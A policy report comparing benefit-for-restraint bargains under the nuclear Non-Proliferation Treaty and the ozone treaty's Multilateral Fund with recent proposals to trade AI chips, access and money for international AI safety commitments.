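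Miller explains this by arguing that a public nuclear industry attracts attention and creates dependence. In 60 declassified intelligence assessments, American agencies underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors 15 per cent of the time, and those of other countries 52 per cent of the time. But they overestimated the progress of countries with reactors in 48 per cent of cases, and were not significantly more accurate about them overall. Countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 9 per cent for other countries pursuing weapons. The intelligence figures could be misleading if governments are less willing to release embarrassing assessments.

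Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measured different things. More than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, including Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all pursued weapons at some point. If one of these five signed its agreement before pursuing weapons, Fuhrmann counts it as a country that received help and then sought a bomb, while Miller counts it as one that sought a bomb without an energy programme. Both findings could therefore be right. Research reactors and training may make weapons easier to build, while a power industry that depends on imported fuel gives a government more to lose by seeking them.

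Neither finding is secure. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for training and fuel-cycle help, so the help could come before the weapons programme without causing it. Miller reduced this problem by comparing reactor data with weapons programmes a year later, but governments plan nuclear projects over much longer periods. Miller concedes that the tests have little statistical power because reactors and weapons programmes are rare. The tests can therefore cast doubt on a large effect but can't rule out a moderate one.

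Four scholars challenged Fuhrmann's study soon after it appeared (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010). One of them, Kroenig, had linked the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help: transfers of bomb designs and of enrichment or reprocessing technology. The most general test came from Bell (2016), who re-examined more than thirty factors that earlier studies had found significant. Bell varied the control variables, checked how well the factors predicted cases left out of the analysis, and found that on the whole they explained little. Miller found no significant effect of energy programmes when using two alternative lists of weapons programmes, one by Jo and Gartzke and one by Bleek, but these lists cover largely the same small group of countries.

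The kind of help probably matters more than the amount. A supplier can stop delivering fuel, but it can't take back what an engineer has learned about enrichment.

### North Korea, India and the price of breaking the rules

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor, but construction never began. Meanwhile North Korea was secretly building reactors of its own, and it did not tell the IAEA about them until 1992. Inspectors concluded that it had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision at the last moment.

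The following year the United States negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for deliveries of heavy fuel oil and two light water reactors. North Korea had been caught breaking the rules, yet it was offered far more than most countries that complied. This makes sense if the exchange is seen as a bargain, because North Korea's alternative to a deal was a working bomb programme. But the offer also gave other governments a reason to keep the option of a weapons programme open.

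Both sides were slow to do what they had promised. An international consortium led by the United States began building the first reactor only in 2002. That October the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and soon stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea declared its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, work on the reactor stopped later that year, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. The benefits ended after the alleged breach, but by then North Korea had the plutonium. The NPT lets a member leave at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and it does not require a departing member to return the technology it acquired under the treaty.

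India has obtained the benefits of nuclear trade without renouncing nuclear weapons. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and from 1978 the United States required buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India never accepted this condition and tested more weapons in 1998, but in September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted it from the safeguards requirement at the request of the United States.

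In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and maintain its voluntary halt to testing. But it kept its weapons and could go on making material for more. The group's rules did not allow this for any other buyer outside the five recognised powers. The exemption also let India run its civilian reactors on imported uranium and save its own limited supply for military use.

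The Indian case is strong evidence against treating nuclear trade as a reward for joining the NPT. It fits Verdier's account better, because the United States wanted India as a partner in Asia and negotiated special terms. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption but did not get one, although China has continued to sell it reactors. No member left the NPT over the Indian deal, which suggests that most of them did not stay for access to technology.

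Punishment has been just as uneven. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more urgent. South Africa's leaders, by contrast, believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons programme, so the sanctions gave them little reason to stop. For conditions to work, benefits must return when a country complies as well as end when it does not.

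The IAEA has been more consistent in at least one case. In 2007 its board suspended or limited 22 of Iran's 55 technical cooperation projects after the UN Security Council demanded a halt to Iranian enrichment. These projects were worth too little to change Iran's policy.

### The 2026 review conference and Iran

The NPT's 191 members review it every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as had the previous two. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*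 (Elbahtimy, 2026) nevertheless concludes that members came remarkably close to agreement.

The final draft still referred to Article VI and supported a ban on nuclear tests, but its language on disarmament was weaker than the first version's. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including criticism of countries that expand their arsenals and a call for a successor to New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the lack of progress to the nuclear powers' resistance and the war with Iran.

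Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments, even as they accused one another of secret tests and military build-ups. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this cooperation. But the powers were less united on enforcement. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was removed, apparently because Russia objected. If the treaty depends on cooperation between rivals, this division may be more dangerous than the failure to agree on a document.

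The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected their own promises, they were wrong to expect other countries to keep theirs. Most other countries have done so anyway so far. Iran is the closest to leaving the treaty, more for security reasons than because disarmament has been slow.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA dates from 2002, when an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits. Because Iran lost the relief while it was keeping to the nuclear terms, any later offer of sanctions relief is harder to believe.

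Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have not been able to visit the sites damaged in 2025 or check Iran's stock of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (刁 and 沙达提, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, Xinhua, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, Associated Press, 2026).

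Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September. It runs on Russian fuel, which Iran could lose by shutting them out. This fits Miller's argument that dependence on imports encourages restraint, although Bushehr is also the site where Iran has least to hide.

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT and building up a deterrent. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iranian society and among its leaders. On 23 November the head of the parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a law on withdrawal once the leadership decided, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета.

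Membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not protect Iran's facilities from attack, so Iran has less reason to stay in than before. But leaving could provoke another attack and might lead Russia to stop supplying fuel. For now Iran may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving, because the threat gives other governments a reason to offer it something, and Iran can still choose to stay.

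## The ozone treaty: paying countries to give up chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to one of the clearest exchanges of restraint for benefits in any treaty, though it does not use the term benefit-sharing. Developing countries agreed to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In return, rich countries pay for the switch and help them obtain the replacement technology. The ozone treaty has a fund whose budget governments renew every three years, whereas the nuclear treaty promised technology without naming a sum.

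The best-known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They were cheap, safe to handle and easy to make. Developing countries used little of them in 1987, but *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate from that period that China and India alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. Both countries could gain leverage simply by industrialising as rich countries had done, without threatening anyone.

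### How the Fund pays

The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person per year. They could increase their use in the meantime. The grace period attracted few of them. When governments began negotiating a revision, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined.

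In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty's finance article, sets out its terms. Rich countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments, on top of their other aid, and the Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance.

An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $600,000 of new equipment and spends an extra $200,000 on more expensive chemicals while it adjusts, but saves $50,000 because the new process wastes less. Its incremental cost is $750,000. If the Fund pays exactly that, the donors keep the whole surplus, as under the Biodiversity Convention's similar rule. Developing countries may have accepted this because they also benefit from the ozone layer, and because a converted factory often has newer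 equipment. There is also room to negotiate, because the Fund covers "agreed" incremental costs. DeSombre notes that much of the money buys equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in donor countries, so those companies gain as well.

To get a grant, a government applies through an agency such as the World Bank. The Fund's secretariat reviews the proposal and can send it back for changes. An Executive Committee with equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries then decides. If the committee has to vote, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither side can outvote the other. The committee was strict from the start, and at its third meeting it rejected every work programme that the agencies had submitted.

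At first the Fund paid for one factory at a time, which left a loophole. In 1996 China applied for money to convert a plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building other halon plants. The committee stopped this kind of funding and required a country to show that its total consumption of a chemical was falling before it could get money to close or convert a plant that made it. The committee also refused to pay for plants built after August 1995, so that companies couldn't build factories just to collect money for closing them.

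The Fund came to pay in instalments, or tranches, as it did for China's CFC factories. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay $150 million, or $3 for each kilogram of annual output, to close factories that made about 50,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. China was to get $20 million at the start and then $13 million a year if auditors confirmed that production had stayed below a falling limit. The country shut nearly all its remaining CFC production in July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline.

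Paying in instalments protected both sides. If China had produced too much, donors could have kept the next $13 million. If donors had stopped paying, China would still have had the factories it had not yet closed. This protection weakened towards the end of the plan, when there was little money left to withhold.

### What donors paid and what countries phased out

The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion. Donors have paid in less, partly because a budget can include unspent money from the previous one. Some donors also paid late. At talks in Copenhagen in 1992, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their first two years of contributions and unwilling to pledge more, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. By early 1999 the Fund had received $847 million, about 82 per cent of the amount implied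 by its budgets for 1991 to 1998.

Governments agreed on the latest budget in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Fund will have $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is left over. The budget for the previous three years was $965 million. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The new budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate.

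The leftover money suggests that a shortage of funds was not the main obstacle to projects. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had complained that the Fund was spending too little and missing opportunities (EIA 2025). But the gap also shows how flexible the promise to meet all agreed costs is, because the donors help decide which costs count and how much money there will be.

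The results are much better documented than those of most treaties in this report. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The Fund can take credit for only part of this, because rich countries used most of the chemicals in the 1980s and received nothing from it. DeSombre reports that by early 1999 the Fund had approved nearly 3,000 projects, which it expected to end the consumption of 119,000 tonnes of these substances a year, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. About a third of that consumption had already ended. DeSombre was still unsure whether developing countries would complete the phase-out, but they were due to stop using CFCs by 2010 and very largely did.

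Developing countries are now giving up HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and do less harm to ozone. EIA found them ahead of schedule in 2025, with consumption down to 12,857 weighted tonnes. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they are also cutting HFCs, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. The Fund had only begun to pay for these cuts by then. Its first-stage plans for 91 countries cost $174.5 million, an average of $1.9 million each, so other causes may explain much of the early fall.

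### Did the money bring in China and India?

China and India refused to join the original treaty. In 1990 their delegations asked for money to cover the incremental costs of giving up the chemicals, a delay of about ten years, and access to technology. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, clashed with the United States and other industrial countries over the revisions. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that at the end of the London meeting she said many of India's concerns "have now been met" and promised to urge her government to join, a day after China had made a similar announcement. China joined in 1991 and India in June 1992.

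This is about as close as negotiation records come to showing that a payment changed a government's mind. However, the treaty also required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. India joined shortly before the export ban took effect.

DeSombre argues that the trade ban alone could not have brought in the large producers. A country that made no CFCs had to join to be sure of getting them, but China and India could supply themselves. They could also have supplied other countries that stayed out, creating a rival trading bloc. The economist Scott Barrett gives the ban more weight. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an Inside Climate News article that draws on Barrett's work, says India joined both because its potential export market was shrinking and because it would be paid to phase out CFCs.

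The two explanations are compatible, because the money and the ban made each other more effective. In an invented example, giving up CFCs costs a producer country 60 more than it gains from a healthier ozone layer. While few countries have joined, staying out costs it only 10 in lost trade, so it will demand at least 50 to join. Once most of its customers are members, staying out costs it 40, so a payment of 20 is enough. Each country that joins for the money therefore makes it more expensive for the others to stay out. Because of this interaction, nobody can neatly credit one share of the treaty's membership to the Fund and the rest to the ban.

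Statistical studies of other treaties give the ban some support. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* found that, across 647 environmental treaties, each extra clause restricting trade was associated with about 15 per cent more countries joining after the treaty took effect. Treaties with funding or technical assistance also attracted more late joiners, much as the study of assistance in 211 treaties had found. But the link with trade restrictions is fragile: the main estimate fell by 38 to 46 per cent, and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level, once the analysis controlled for the total population or combined economic output of the original members. Countries may have been joining treaties because large economies belonged to them, whatever the trade rules. The study does not test the Montreal Protocol separately, and it acknowledges that Beron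 and colleagues (2003) dispute that trade rules made this treaty more attractive.

A related study, *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements*, covered 2,097 treaties and found that trade-restricting clauses gave members no trading advantage over outsiders. If so, the typical clause probably does little to persuade countries to join. But many of these clauses cover matters such as quarantine and labelling, which are very different from a ban on trade with non-members, so the average result is weak evidence about the ozone treaty.

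The Fund was probably necessary to get China and India to join when they did, and the trade ban probably reduced how much donors needed to offer. For small countries that imported all their CFCs, the ban alone may have been enough to get them to join.

Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* argues more broadly that countries usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives, and most treaties fail to do so. Barrett doubts that negotiators could simply copy the ozone treaty's solution. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) warns that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Refusing to trade in a few chemicals does members little harm, whereas restricting trade in everything made with fossil fuels would also hurt the countries imposing the restrictions.

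### Substitutes and the chemical industry

According to DeSombre's history, companies did not have cheap substitutes for CFCs ready when the treaty was being negotiated, which is evidence against the idea that they would have switched without it. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for new substitutes in the early 1980s and started again only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year an industry group said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Many of the later substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced.

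Companies developed substitutes for the chemicals because regulation guaranteed them customers. American producers expected strict rules at home and preferred an international treaty, which would bind their foreign competitors too. The United States also taxed the chemicals, and the rate for the most damaging CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995. By the mid-1990s, many of the taxed chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax. Some analysts credit the phase-out more to such taxes than to the treaty, although DeSombre doubts that governments would have imposed the taxes without the treaty.

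All this helps explain why rich countries gave up the chemicals and were willing to pay others to do the same. It explains less about developing countries, which had little reason to buy more expensive substitutes in the early 1990s. The large producers among them increased their output, and by the end of the decade China made 90 per cent of the world's halons.

The Fund may have encouraged some of this growth. The treaty froze each developing country's CFC use at its average for 1995 to 1997, so using more in those years raised its later limit. Governments also expected donors to pay for the eventual conversion, and higher output strengthened their position in later talks. In 1999 Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out unless more money became available. Paying countries to stop something can give them a reason to do more of it first, and the committee's cut-off date for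 new plants only partly removed that reason.

### Smuggling and unexplained emissions

Because rich countries stopped making CFCs years before developing countries did, smugglers could buy them legally in one place and sell them illegally in another. By industry estimates in the mid-1990s, up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. Many went into car air conditioners in the United States, where converting a car to a new coolant cost $200 to $800. DeSombre expected the trade to fade as old cars wore out, and considered it an acceptable side effect of the taxes and staggered deadlines that had made the treaty work.

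Russia was a harder case because it counted as a developed country under the treaty, and so was not entitled to money from the Multilateral Fund, but its economy was collapsing when its deadline arrived. Other members gave it more time, and it became a major source of smuggled CFCs. Members still deal with breaches case by case. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) records nine decisions under the non-compliance procedure at a single meeting.

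That procedure relies heavily on countries' own reports, which can be wrong. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries reported almost no production. A study the following year traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell back after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown on illegal producers.

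The increase began after the plan to close China's CFC factories had ended, when donors could no longer withhold instalments under it. But China was still receiving money to phase out HCFCs, so donors still had some leverage. A more likely explanation than lost leverage is that the Fund's contract was with the Chinese government, while small illegal factories could profit from making a cheap chemical that inspectors were no longer looking for.

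Similar doubts remain about other chemicals. EIA points out that reported production of HCFCs in developing countries has exceeded reported consumption every year since 2014. Stockpiles or exports could account for some of the difference, but so could unrecorded use. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making one of the HCFCs, and the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports imply. In Kigali, members encouraged one another to share their measurements voluntarily.

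The parties could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the global South. The Fund has begun to address the shortage itself. In July 2026 its committee decided to pilot projects that improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

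## Proposals to trade AI benefits for safety commitments

Frontier AI states have more kinds of benefits to offer than donors under the ozone treaty, who had money and replacement technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides these benefits into the resources developers use to build AI systems, access to the finished systems, and a share of the money made from AI.

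The most expensive resource is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI used $78 million worth of compute to train GPT-4 and Google used $191 million worth to train Gemini Ultra. A government could donate chips, subsidise time in commercial data centres, or set up a shared pool, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. It could also share data, train engineers or publish training methods. These resources are more useful together, because chips are of little use without engineers. Engineers may also leave the country that receives the help. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

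People can use a finished system through an app or through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model and run it themselves. Cost is an obstacle in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, or 21 per cent of $1,145, the highest average income at which the World Bank classes a country as low-income. Companies could charge less in those countries, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

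Money is the most flexible benefit, since recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else. Companies could pay recipients directly, or governments could tax the companies and distribute the proceeds.

These benefits differ in how well a provider can make them conditional.

| Benefit | What the recipient keeps if the provider stops |
|---|---|
| API access or rented compute | Only the work already done |
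| Money | Past payments |
| Chips | The chips, which lose value as better ones appear |
| Training for engineers | The skills, if the engineers stay |
| Model weights | The whole model |

API access resembles reactor fuel, while model weights are more like knowledge of uranium enrichment.

Additionality is a harder problem, because companies already sell much of this. In January 2025 ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states, though not in parts of Ukraine. Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit-sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through the market. Models that anyone can download are months behind the best closed ones, so an offer of ordinary access gives a country little it could not get anyway. An offer has more bargaining value if it includes things the country could not otherwise get because of export controls, secrecy or cost.

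### Which motives involve a bargain

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing, two of which don't require the recipient to give anything in return. One is economic, since AI could raise incomes in poorer countries or help support workers whose jobs it automates. The other is technological self-determination, meaning that countries can build and regulate AI for themselves instead of depending on a few foreign suppliers.

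The remaining motive is geopolitical. A frontier AI state might share benefits to get others to adopt safety standards, to persuade a rival to stop racing, to improve its own security, or to win allies. Only the first two aims require a safety commitment in return. A state can improve its own security without an exchange. If it gives its neighbours better cyber-defences, it gains whenever those defences stop an attack from spreading, whatever the neighbours do. Similarly, the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit would hurt both. Winning allies does involve an exchange, but an ally can offer diplomatic support or export controls against a rival without promising anything about AI safety.

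The motives can also conflict. A contract might require a country to use one company's cloud services or forbid it to develop competing models. Such terms could suit the provider but leave the recipient more dependent than before. Dennis and colleagues also worry that a frontier AI state could withdraw benefits after a country had planned around them. Making benefits conditional makes a bargain enforceable, but a recipient that wants self-determination may see the conditions as coercion.

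The Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, has a mainly economic motive. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large, on the order of 1 per cent of the world's economic output (now more than $1 trillion a year). *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) uses the clause as its example of deliberate sharing, as opposed to the spread of AI through markets. The clause is a pledge rather than a bargain because the recipients would owe nothing in return.

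*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would give its members access to advanced AI. It noted that poor countries' difficulties go much deeper than a lack of access, so the body would also have to pay for education, infrastructure and local businesses, and that it was unclear whether this would be an effective way to promote development. The body might also spread dangerous technology. One remedy the paper suggested was to admit only countries that had joined a system of AI governance, so that countries would get access to AI in exchange for joining.

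Some treaty proposals repeat the mistakes of earlier agreements by promising benefits in vague terms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have each member "collaborate in good-faith" towards measures for distributing AI's benefits worldwide, which is as vague as the nuclear treaty's article on peaceful technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends controlled flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, and cites the technology-transfer provisions of the TRIPS agreement as a model. Few of the programmes reported under those provisions fitted the obligation, so an AI agreement modelled on them would probably need definitions and outside checks that TRIPS lacks.

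### Four proposals read as contracts

Four other proposals describe duties and enforcement in enough detail to compare as contracts. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a club led by the United States and its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a "Secure Chips Agreement" to a new international AI agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty under which governments would pause a model if auditors found it too risky. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft text for a much stricter agreement.

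| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Conditional safety treaty | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | States that gain most from frontier AI | States that make advanced chips | Not fixed | Members that make chips |
| Who receives | Members, especially poorer ones | Any state that complies | Perhaps states without frontier AI | All members |
| Benefit | Model access, compute, training or cash | The right to buy chips in large numbers | Perhaps AI resources and technology | The right to buy and use chips under supervision |
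| Asked in return | Safety rules at home; keeping risky AI from non-members | Safeguards on frontier AI; tracking of chips | Audits of large models, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No large training runs; no research towards superintelligence |
| Who checks | International experts and other members | The new agency | National AI safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | A technical body, plus the United States and China |
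| On breach | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | No more chips until the state complies | States enforce the rules themselves | Closer monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort |

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The club it proposes would get its leverage from chips. In 2024 the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. Members would choose from a menu of benefits, and poorer members would help write the terms from the start.

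O'Keefe describes benefit-sharing partly as compensation for the burdens of regulation. If the shared benefits only covered those burdens, the frontier AI states would keep the whole surplus, as under an incremental-cost rule. O'Keefe wants more generous terms, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

Such a rival offer raises the amount the club must pay, as an invented example shows. A country could earn $350 million a year from data centres with no safety rules, or $300 million under the club's rules. While the club controls all the chips, the country would earn nothing outside it and would join without being paid. If a rival's weaker chips would let the country earn $320 million with no rules, the club would have to offer at least $20 million a year. Once the rival's chips were just as good, the club would have to offer at least $50 million. Export controls and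 benefit-sharing therefore work together, as the trade ban and the Multilateral Fund did for ozone.

The country in the example has land, electricity and investors. A poor country with no AI industry has almost nothing to regulate, so its signature adds little to safety and it has little bargaining power. Many members of the nuclear treaty were in a similar position because they had no means of building a bomb. O'Keefe's moral case for sharing with such countries may be sound, but they would be relying on the club's generosity.

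O'Keefe also warns that a member could take shared compute or model weights and then leave. Expulsion would be a serious penalty for a country that uses models through an API, but much less so for one that already holds the weights. The proposal depends on governments being willing to regulate strictly, and O'Keefe doubts they would be as strict with AI systems they develop themselves for national security.

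**The Secure Chips Agreement** offers less and could be easier to enforce. It copies the nuclear treaty's safeguards rule for suppliers. States that make chips would sell the most advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that an international agency had found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again, an assurance South Africa lacked under American sanctions.

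The penalty would work because companies at the frontier have to keep buying new chips. If chips lose half their value for frontier work every two years, a country cut off by suppliers would still have half its capacity after two years and a quarter after four. This would be slower than ending API access, but far more reliable than trying to recover a set of weights.

The scheme would create an incentive to smuggle chips or learn to make them, and it would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. The proposal accepts both points but argues that American export controls already have these effects, and that the scheme would at least give China, which those controls shut out, a way to regain access. In December 2025 President Trump gave China a different way by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers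 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best, so the controls still had some force, but a country that can buy good chips has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

**The conditional treaty.** Scholefield and colleagues reviewed recent proposals and found wide support for regulating models whose training uses more than a threshold number of calculations. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a 10,000-fold range. Under the treaty they propose, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and audit models above it. If an institute judged a risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure the developer stopped.

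They consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, yet the provisions they list include neither. Under the treaty as written, each frontier AI state accepts limits in exchange for the others doing the same. States that train no large models would give up nothing, and their only benefit would be a safer world. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a way to put pressure on all states. An international body would certify states that met safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This is close to the ozone treaty's trade ban, and it would have the most effect if the United States and China both adopted it.

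**The superintelligence agreement.** Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that using current methods to build AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would require approval for those above 10²². Members would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

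In return, members could go on running existing models and buying chips. Under the draft, chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to anyone else would be refused by default. The draft would allow transfers of chipmaking machines only if the governing council agreed unanimously, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw, much as North Korea did with plutonium.

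The denial of chips would not be total, because a non-member could still rent supervised chips in a member country, although Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could ban this too. The larger threat is that the draft would let members seize or destroy AI hardware in any country, member or not, where there was credible evidence of work on superintelligence. A country that stayed out would therefore not keep the position it had before the agreement. For a government with ambitions in AI, this is closer to an ultimatum than to an offer of benefits, whatever its merits for safety.

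The penalties would also fall unevenly. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members, and it would decide by consensus. On the draft's wording, either country could block a finding that it had broken the agreement, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and countermeasures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is yet worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

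*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". It offers governments a set of mechanisms instead of a single treaty, and considers what poorer states need before they can use them. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The combination makes sense because the same model can help a hospital and a weapons programme. But a country could want the first two parts and resist the third, so negotiators would have to put all three in one package, as developing countries tried to do in the seed talks.

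### Benefits and power

The benefits a country will accept in return for a safety commitment depend on what it has to give up. Subsidised API access might persuade a government to adopt a safety standard it has no strong reason to oppose. It would hardly persuade China to abandon its most advanced AI projects, since the United States could end the access later, when China had already fallen behind. China would probably want something that protected its position, such as a veto over how the leading systems are trained and used.

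The first kind of offer shares benefits, which leaves the relative strength of the two sides much as it was, while the second shares power, which changes it. The two overlap, because enough money, given irrevocably, also makes a country more powerful. Providers can share benefits without sharing power by offering older models, slower access, or systems built for a single purpose such as medicine.

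The superintelligence draft combines sharing benefits with sharing power. China and the United States would each get a veto on the council, and their inspectors would both have to approve any training run above the lower limit. Other members would get chips but have little say unless the two agreed to add them to the council. This division of power matches their leverage, since no agreement could work without the two leading states. In Chips for Peace, the frontier AI states would share benefits but mostly keep the power, so the offer suits small countries better than a rival.

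None of these proposals offers the leading states benefits in return for restraint. Those states would provide the benefits, and they also run most of the dangerous projects. Benefit-sharing can secure the cooperation of countries that might host, supply or copy those projects, but the leading states' restraint has to come from fear of the technology, domestic pressure, or a matching promise from their rivals.

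### What governments already trade

Governments have been exchanging AI benefits for several years, mostly for things other than safety.

| Programme | What recipients get | What the provider gets | Safety commitment from recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deal with the United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Advanced chips | Investment in American data centres | Protection against diversion of chips |
| US approval of H200 sales to China, 2025 | Chips a generation behind the best | A quarter of the revenue | None on how they develop AI |
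| American AI Exports Program, 2025 | Packages of chips, models and applications, with help on financing | Market share | None beyond export rules |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Joint projects and more secure supplies | Allies in the chip and mineral supply chain | None on AI models |
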